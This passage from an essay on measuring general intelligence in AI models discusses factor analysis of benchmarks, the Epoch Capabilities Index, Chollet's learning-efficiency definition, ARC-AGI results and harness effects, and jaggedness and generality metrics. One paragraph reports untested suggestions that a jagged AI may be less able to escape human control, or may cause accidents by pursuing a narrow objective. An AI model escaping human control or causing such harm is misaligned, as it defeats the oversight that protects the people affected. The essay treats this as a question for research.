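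Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five benchmark scores. The ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven of them were negative. He takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the subtraction nearly guarantees such a result. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own general level on one benchmark has to be below it on others. If five quantities always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts, their average correlation is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, so we would expect an average close to Krakauer's even if no skill came at the expense of another.

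The remaining positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairs may reflect two narrower abilities, one for hard reasoning and one for carrying out procedures. However, the second component accounted for only about 7% of the variation, and a second component was not larger than chance would produce in any of the shuffling tests.

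### How many abilities can produce one factor

Spearman's critics accepted his correlations but denied that a single ability caused them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests will correlate if each draws on many small skills and the selections overlap. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test uses 60 of them, picked at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. By the formula above, the first component of ten such tests would account for 64% of the variation. That is close to what Ilić and Gignac found, even though the example includes no general ability.

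Other theories explain the correlation without a single general ability. For instance, separate abilities may strengthen one another as a child develops, as when reading helps with mathematics. Krakauer therefore distinguishes "psychometric *g*", a statistical summary of scores, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that causes them. All the studies of AI models above measure psychometric *g*.

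Language models' test scores also have common causes that people's scores don't. Developers train the models on overlapping internet text and try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Model size is another common cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines whether tests measure the abilities they are supposed to measure ("construct validity"). He argues that ordinary factor analysis of language models mostly picks up their size, because larger models do better at nearly everything.

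Kearns built a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects several capabilities, and these capabilities affect its scores, with some error. This statistical model fitted results from a large public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than an existing method based on principal components. This is good evidence that once we know the AI models' sizes, we don't need a general ability to explain their scores. It doesn't rule out a general ability, since size might improve everything by increasing that single ability.

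Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. AlphaGo looked like a product of the contingent world, because it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models looked more like products of the deep world, because training them to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

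Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks from 2023 onwards. It filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the pattern look tidier than it is. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weight to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

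Anthropic had concentrated on programming and multi-step tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be to check whether a benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with the general component. That is hard because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for them.

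Researchers disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. It links the disagreement to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most human abilities, and AI may need a different range.

### A factor describes the systems tested

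The correlation between test scores can change with the group of systems tested. The invented scores below are for four language models and two chess engines.

| System | Chess | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Language model A | 1 | 2 |
| Language model B | 2 | 1 |
| Language model C | 3 | 4 |
| Language model D | 4 | 3 |
| Chess engine E | 10 | 0 |
| Chess engine F | 10 | 0 |

Among the four language models, chess and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.6. Adding the engines changes it to −0.67, although the models' scores stay the same. The first component would still account for 84% of the variation, but it would give the two tests opposite signs, so it would measure how far a system specialises in chess rather than its general ability. A large first component is therefore a general factor only if it gives all the tests the same sign.

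If there were more tests, adding chess engines alone would weaken only the correlations that involve chess. The other tests might correlate even more strongly, because the engines would score zero on all of them. To weaken the general factor across all the tests, we would have to add many kinds of specialist, such as systems that only fold proteins or only transcribe speech. The studies of AI models leave such systems out. The strong general factors they found show that general-purpose language models resemble one another in what they do well, but not whether a chess engine belongs on the same scale.

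Adding people causes a similar problem. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, analyzes AI models together with nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can reproduce both patterns. A version with four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long multi-step tasks and older question-and-answer tests, predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than a single scale did.

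That doesn't show there are exactly four abilities. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of scales until the researchers added assumptions about how groups of people and successive models compare, and even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. There is stronger evidence that one scale is too few, because the disagreement is visible in the raw scores.

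Haznitrama and colleagues found similar reversals. On the pattern test, people did better with pictures than with text, while models did better with text. In the search for hidden tokens, people scored 98% when they could see a full record of their moves, while several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version with the same record. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse on the same versions of the tests as people did. The other eight showed no such pattern or tended towards the reverse.

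### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most published comparisons of AI models cannot rely on all the models having taken the same tests. Old and new models often have no useful test in common, because a test that separates the new ones is much too hard for the old ones. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on research-level mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is far more capable.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way round this, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They suppose that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

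score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. If the slope is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% when it is two units above. With a steeper slope, a small gain in capability makes a large difference to the score.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a harder one, and a new model scores 50% on the harder one. If both slopes are 1, the harder test is two units more difficult than the easy one, so the new model is two units more capable than the old one, even though it never took the easy test. Ho and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. From 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible number, they estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that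 best fit the data.

The result is a single ranking of all the models that looks sensible at the extremes, with GPT-5 at the top and much older models far below. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation.

The formula underestimated Claude models on a programming benchmark and overestimated them on GeoBench, which uses images. More recently, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general index would suggest. They did worse at mathematics, but for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 that gap had shrunk to less than one point. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160,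 but less well at other things.

Two models can therefore have the same index but very different profiles, each better than the other on some benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may receive a low index even if it is very capable in its own field. The index also leaves out speed, price and many kinds of useful work that have no benchmark. Ho and colleagues think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions and answers would stay the same.

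Difficulty on this scale means difficulty for AI models, so a task that any child can do counts as very hard if most models fail it. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, the index does not measure goal reflection.

### Does the scale have a meaningful unit?

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark to 0, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI still describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

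Test scores can't establish that. To see why, let A = e<sup>C</sup> for each model and B = e<sup>D</sup> for each benchmark. The formula then becomes

score = A<sup>α</sup> / (A<sup>α</sup> + B<sup>α</sup>),

which gives exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. No result could favour C over A as the measure of capability, but the two measures disagree about distances.

| Model | C | A |
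|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 4.06 |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4.95 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 8.08 |
| o3-mini (high setting) | 2.29 | 9.87 |

The step from Claude 2.0 to GPT-4 is the same size on C as the step from GPT-4.5 to o3-mini, but on A the second step is twice as large. The objection doesn't change the ranking of the models, because A rises whenever C does. It does undermine claims about how much better one model is than another, and about whether progress is steady, since A grows exponentially if C rises by the same amount every year.

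Time horizons seem to avoid the problem, since they are in minutes of a skilled person's work and have a real zero. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts them fairly well, using the formula

time horizon = e<sup>3.69C − 4.58</sup>.

This gives about 46 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 108 for o3 and 181 for GPT-5. Minutes are a real unit of working time, but their relationship to capability is as uncertain as the index's. If minutes were units of capability, the 73-minute gain from o3 to GPT-5 would exceed all the progress in AI up to o1, which is hard to believe. A task that takes twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice the ability, and its length also depends on who does it, since an expert may finish in ten minutes what takes a beginner a day.

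The choice of scale also affects the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units of C a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. On a different scale, the change could look larger or smaller even with the same test scores. Their method also falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of the histories they simulated with steady progress.

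## Is general intelligence the ability to learn rather than the ability to perform?

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what a system can do, whether it learned to do it in an hour or its developers spent years preparing it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that this is the wrong thing to measure. He distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two people start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for the same number of hours, the one who ends up playing better is more intelligent.

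He objects to measuring skill because developers can give a system skill without making it better at learning, either by building in knowledge of the task or by training the system on huge amounts of data. For example, a program could store every situation it meets along with a good response, and handle a new situation by copying the response to the most similar old one. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would never get better at learning.

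Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which played a version of the video game Dota 2 limited to 16 of its more than 100 characters. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet expresses his definition as a formula, which is, in slightly simplified notation,

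I = Avg<sub>T</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> × θ<sub>T</sub> × Σ<sub>C</sub> p<sub>C</sub> × GD / (P + E) ]

Its symbols have these meanings:

- T is a task, and Avg is the average over all the tasks in a chosen scope.
- θ<sub>T</sub> is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω<sub>T</sub> is the value someone places on reaching it.
- C is a course of practice that brings the system to that level, and p<sub>C</sub> is its probability.
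- GD is the "generalisation difficulty". It is the share of the solution still missing if one has only the system's initial knowledge and the simplest behaviour that would have worked perfectly in practice.
- P is the system's built-in knowledge, or "priors", as a share of the solution.
- E is its experience, meaning the relevant new information it receives during practice, again as a share of the solution.

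Chollet defines GD, P and E by the lengths of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter define the complexity of environments, so nobody can calculate GD, P or E exactly. But invented numbers can show how the formula works. Suppose three systems reach the same skill at one task and always succeed, and ω<sub>T</sub> × θ<sub>T</sub> is 1.

| System | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
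| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Program with the whole solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two learners get the same practice. The slow one has to see the same information several times before absorbing it, and the formula counts that information as new each time. The program in the last row performs as well as the others but scores zero because it had nothing to learn.

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet takes goals as given. He treats the scoring rule as part of the task and does not try to model why a system would want a high score. His formula therefore leaves out goal reflection. It still measures an instrumental ability, which is how quickly a system becomes good at achieving goals that someone else has set.

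### Is a chess engine's skill part of intelligence?

On Chollet's definition, the only intelligence involved in a chess engine such as Deep Blue is that of its programmers. He considers such a program no more intelligent than the paper on which someone has written a proof. The engine's chess ability is therefore a product of general intelligence rather than a small or lopsided part of it.

Chollet thinks people once expected a chess machine to need general intelligence because humans use general abilities to play the game. A person with these abilities can learn chess and much else. But a program can play chess without them, so building a chess program does not bring developers closer to a system with general abilities.

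This conclusion applies to finished engines but not to systems that learn. Chollet separates a training procedure, which can be intelligent, from the trained program it produces, which has only skill. The procedure that trained AlphaZero therefore has some intelligence, though only for board games. If another learner could master all the same games from as little practice and also learn many other things, the procedure's learning ability would be a subset of that learner's, so the subset picture can still be right about learners.

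*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) goes further, claiming that on Chollet's definition a more intelligent system is also more *generally* intelligent, since it can acquire a broader range of skills. Chollet's formula does not guarantee a broader range, because a system that came to need half as much practice for the tasks it can already learn would score higher without being able to learn anything new.

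Another difficulty is that many systems stop learning once their developers release them. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) points out that such a system has no current learning efficiency but still has intelligence, because it keeps what it learned. Similarly, a mathematician who could no longer form new memories might still solve hard problems. Chollet could reply that solving an unfamiliar problem is itself a small act of learning, and he does say that real tests involve the whole system as it adapts. That reply does not cover the skilled use of old knowledge, which people also call intelligence.

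*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a more moderate view, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that it is all there is to intelligence. Chollet does not insist that it is. He says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to give researchers a useful target.

### Are people general?

Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Chollet denies that human intelligence is general in an absolute sense. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They handle spatial puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

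He concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to some scope of tasks. He recommends measuring AI on tasks that matter to people, because we can't currently assess any other scope meaningfully.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) go further and argue from the same limits that AI researchers should stop aiming at generality. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They say people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

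They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the new aim. A system would have this if it could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast the system learns. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to his calling such an ability "general" and to his using people as the benchmark.

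Their main argument is that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task when it spreads that energy over more tasks. If it spreads the energy over infinitely many, each gets almost nothing. So they expect an AI for folding proteins to do better if it does not also have to fold laundry.

This rules out competence at every task, but not at a very large number of related tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the same resources. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, and early language models beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

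Goldfeder and colleagues also say that models that send different tasks to different internal parts succeed through specialisation. This makes their thesis hard to test, because if one AI became the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry, they could describe it as two specialists in one system.

### General or universal?

LeCun had already argued on a podcast that "general intelligence" is a name for human-level intelligence, which is itself specialised, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through possible sequences of moves.

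In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He said the brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

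Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they are not confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and Hassabis's general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task, given enough resources. They argue that people have neither, because even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

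Neither standard separates broad minds from narrow ones. A cheap laptop is also roughly a Turing machine. With unlimited time and memory, it could try possible rules until one fitted the data, so it is as general as a person in Hassabis's sense. Every finite system falls short of universal intelligence, so falling short does not make people narrow in the way a chess engine is.

A person and an engine differ in how many tasks they could learn in a realistic amount of time, counting only tasks that actually arise. Hassabis agrees with Goldfeder's group that people are remarkably good at learning such tasks. Their dispute about the word "general" is therefore largely verbal, but they disagree substantively about whether to build broad systems or specialists.

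### Testing the ability to learn

Chollet built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI), to go with his definition. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every task is different, so memorised answers don't help. The tasks assume only the "core knowledge" that people seem to be born with, such as ideas of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

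The nonprofit ARC Prize has since produced harder versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task in the second version without training. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. When this version launched in March, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100% and leading AI systems 0.26%.

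AI systems improved quickly on both. In ARC Prize's 2025 contest, which limited computing power, the winning entry scored 24% on the second version. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2% without those limits. The table gives later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, in percent.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
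| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 61.4 | 10.05 |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

GPT-5.6 was almost perfect on the second version but failed nearly all of the third. So a high score on unfamiliar grid puzzles did not show that a model could learn unfamiliar games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

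### The model or the model with its tools?

ARC Prize's summary table omits the conditions behind each score, which can greatly affect the result. A language model plays the games through a "harness", software that passes it the state of the game and determines what it can keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

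| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

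Earlier models had also scored far below what they could achieve with a better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversation. NVIDIA reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same result with a different harness. These are the companies' own accounts of their products, but their results agree.

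So the Standard harness partly measures how well a model manages with a poor memory. The better harnesses didn't necessarily do the learning, since Chollet's definition applies to a whole system and an addition matters only if it supplies knowledge of the task. Letting Astra keep its earlier reasoning gives it no information about the games, and people also remember why they made their last move. The Provider Adapter score therefore seems the better measure of what Astra can learn, though the Standard score seems better for comparing it with models from other companies.

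Other additions do supply knowledge. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent running Gemini 3.7 Flash that scored 96.42 on the public games, just above the human baseline of 95.4. The agent had learned from manuals GPT-5.6 had written about playing the games. This is close to what Chollet means by bought skill, since another system had already done much of the learning.

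Tools that a system makes for itself are a different case. In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding routes, then one for the rules of combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. This is learning by Chollet's definition, because Astra had to discover the rules before it could write the programs. But ARC Prize warns against comparing these results with people's, since the human players couldn't run code.

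### How efficiently did Astra learn?

ARC Prize also counted actions, which is closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency than a score is. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

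ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then need about as many actions as a person. It had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems could finish the games. The finding is strong evidence that AI systems can now do more than repeat skills they acquired in training.

However, the count covers only experience during the game, while Chollet's formula also includes a system's prior knowledge and experience. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read. Its developers may also have trained it on similar games, since the format had been public for months. In 2019 Chollet wrote that AI systems with more extensive built-in knowledge than a test's designers assumed should not take it. People also have years of prior experience, including with video games, so the count leaves out relevant experience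 for both. Astra needed less practice than people did, but nobody knows whether it would still compare favorably if its training were counted too.

The games also test only learning within a single game. A player who mastered each game and then forgot it would do well on ARC-AGI-3 but badly in most jobs. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* that today's models still cannot learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra meets this definition. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

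### Is learning speed uneven too?

We could rank systems by how fast they learn if each had a single speed for all tasks. People don't, as their trouble with four-dimensional puzzles shows. AI systems don't seem to either, since a small model beat most of the leading ones on one of the tasks adapted from rodent experiments.

Some models in ARC Prize's table also change order between the two tests. Inkling 2 Small is 20 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on the grid puzzles and more than seven points behind on the games. GPT-5.6 is two points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the puzzles and far behind on the games. The first reversal might reflect different harnesses, and the two-point lead could be luck. But if the differences are real, neither model in either pair is better on both tests, even though both tests measure learning.

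Averaging does not solve the problem. Suppose two systems have no built-in knowledge of two equally valuable and equally difficult tasks, and need these amounts of practice to reach the same level:

| System | Hours for the first task | Hours for the second task | Average hours | Average speed (tasks per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 11 | 0.275 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 9 | 0.1125 |

B needs less practice on average, but A has the higher average speed because it learns the first task so quickly. Chollet's formula divides by experience on each task before averaging, so it favours A. But he also says that, in a fair comparison, the more intelligent system needs the least experience in the average case, which seems to favour B. The two rules disagree even though both weight the tasks equally.

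Unequal weights leave even more room for disagreement. Chollet calls the value of one scope of tasks over another "entirely subjective". Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to tasks that have "utility" but leave others to define utility, saying the choice hardly affects their argument. That may be true of their case for specialisation, but the choice does affect which of two systems counts as more adaptable.

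Efficiency can also be measured in several ways. Chollet concentrates on information but mentions computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives. Astra needed fewer actions than people, but its run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the same money would have bought about 1,350 human attempts. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. People are therefore almost certainly more energy-efficient, and neither they nor Astra is more efficient on every measure.

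Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison reduce the problem. The systems should be able to learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. If one then needs less experience for every task, it is the better learner however we weight the tasks. If it needs less for some tasks and more for others, we could ask which system's learning is improving faster, but that rate might also differ between domains.

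## What can describe general capability better than one score?

A system can be quick to learn one task and slow to learn another, so defining intelligence as the ability to learn does not produce a single ranking either. Researchers have proposed several other ways to describe general capability, and one important difference between them is how they treat a very high score on one task among low scores on others. A weighted mean lets the high score make up for the low ones, while Hendrycks and colleagues' profile of ten domains caps each domain at ten points, so it doesn't show how high the score is.

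### A profile and its spread

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose describing a model by its whole profile together with a number for how uneven it is. They first compare the model with people on each task:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation of people's scores. A z of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the average person. In their example, Morris and colleagues clip these values, so anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped values over N tasks:

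J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z<sub>i</sub> − z̄)<sup>2</sup> ]

where z̄ is their average. The index is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can't exceed 3.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition marked out of 15, has a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's grid puzzles, has a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

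| Model | AIME score | AIME z | ARC-AGI-1 score | ARC-AGI-1 z | Average z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. It is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, so it dominates the older model. It is also more even, because it improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro more at the weaker task than at the stronger one.

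Some of this evening-out comes from the tests' maximum scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 13.20 out of 15 in mathematics, so its successor had little room to improve there. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47, no matter how uneven its abilities were beyond what the tests can measure.

The example also measures mathematics performance against experts but puzzle performance against people in general. If mathematics performance were also measured against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3, and their indexes would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3. Morris and colleagues say they chose the benchmarks only to illustrate the method.

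Clipping stops one very high score from outweighing the others, and it gives a finite value to tasks that people can't do at all. But it also hides how far a score exceeds the limit, as these invented scores show.

| z-scores before clipping | z-scores after clipping | Index without clipping | Index with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 10 | 1.5 |
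| 20 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 8 | 0 |

The system in the last row is far more superhuman at one task than at the other, yet it scores as perfectly smooth on the index. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human standard, such as the 99.9th percentile. That would make the ceiling easier to interpret, but the index would still not capture differences above it.

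The index also doesn't distinguish a specialist from a generalist with one weakness. Suppose one system has a z-score of 3 on one task and −3 on nine others, and another has 3 on nine tasks and −3 on one. Both have an index of 1.8, but their average z-scores are −2.4 and 2.4, so anyone who reports the index should report the average too.

Individual people don't typically have an index of 0 either. Morris and colleagues compare models with groups because no single person is equally good at everything. If people's scores on two tests follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, about 7% of people would have an index of at least 0.91, and about one person in 400 would have an index of 1.50. To judge whether a model is unusually jagged, we would need to know how the index varies among people on the same tests.

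Morris and colleagues suggest that a jagged system may be less able to escape human control because it needs people to fill its gaps. They also suggest that it may cause accidents by pursuing a narrow objective without common sense. They have not tested either idea. The index alone probably can't settle either one, since it does not show which abilities are strong.

### The floor across tasks

Morris and colleagues rate how advanced a system is by its floor, the level of general capability above which its peaks rise. The idea comes from *Levels of AGI*, an earlier paper by Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers. That paper calls a system "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, "Competent" if it matches the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. The highest level is "Superhuman", for systems that outperform everyone.

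The scheme rates narrow and general systems separately. A chess engine can be Superhuman as a narrow system, but its skill at chess doesn't raise its general level. Unlike a weighted mean, the scheme doesn't require anyone to decide how many points of chess count as much as one point of reading. The levels must still be comparable across tasks, so the scheme uses percentiles of skilled adults.

A strict floor is a system's lowest score. If a system is at Expert level on nine tasks but has no long-term memory, its floor is the bottom level. *Levels of AGI* requires a given level on most cognitive tasks rather than all of them, so the same system could count as Expert. Hendrycks et al. and Chen et al. have a similar disagreement about whether a system without memory can be generally intelligent.

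Allowing exceptions makes the floor less sensitive to one odd failure, but someone has to decide how many exceptions to allow and what counts as one task. If memory were divided into five tasks, a system with poor memory could exceed the allowed number of exceptions because of that one weakness. With a strict floor, adding tasks to the list can lower the floor but never raise it. For example, an adult's floor would be zero if the list included detecting electric fields in water.

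The floor can also be a poor guide to what a system might do. Morris and colleagues warn that people who track only the floor could be surprised by sudden peaks, and that a system with the right peaks might transform society before its floor reaches the level of AGI. They think such a system would probably still need some minimum of memory or planning, even if it were brilliant at mathematics. The relevant floor for judging danger is therefore the system's lowest level among the abilities a dangerous plan would need, as in the threshold reading of the risk argument.

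### Separating capability from generality

A mean or a floor combines how much a system can do with how broadly it can do it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) measures these separately. An agent with limited resources can't succeed at everything, so the paper treats generality as comprehensive performance up to some level of difficulty. The table illustrates this with invented percentages of tasks solved.

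| System | Very easy | Easy | Hard | Very hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The two systems have the same average. System A can do everything up to a certain difficulty, so it is general, though not very capable. System B might solve every chess problem but no language problems, regardless of difficulty. High ability in one narrow area therefore adds to a system's capability but makes the system less general.

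The method needs a ranking of tasks by difficulty that does not depend on the system being tested. If a task counted as difficult whenever the system failed at it, every system would succeed at all the easy tasks and fail at all the difficult ones, so every system would be perfectly general. If a task counts as difficult when most people fail at it, a system that has trouble with different tasks than people do will appear less general. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did worse on the riddles without a trick than on the real ones. A low score for generality could therefore mean that a system is narrow or that it is strange in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense.

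### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single order of difficulty with 18 scales, one for each kind of demand a task can make. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A story about someone with a false belief might be at level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

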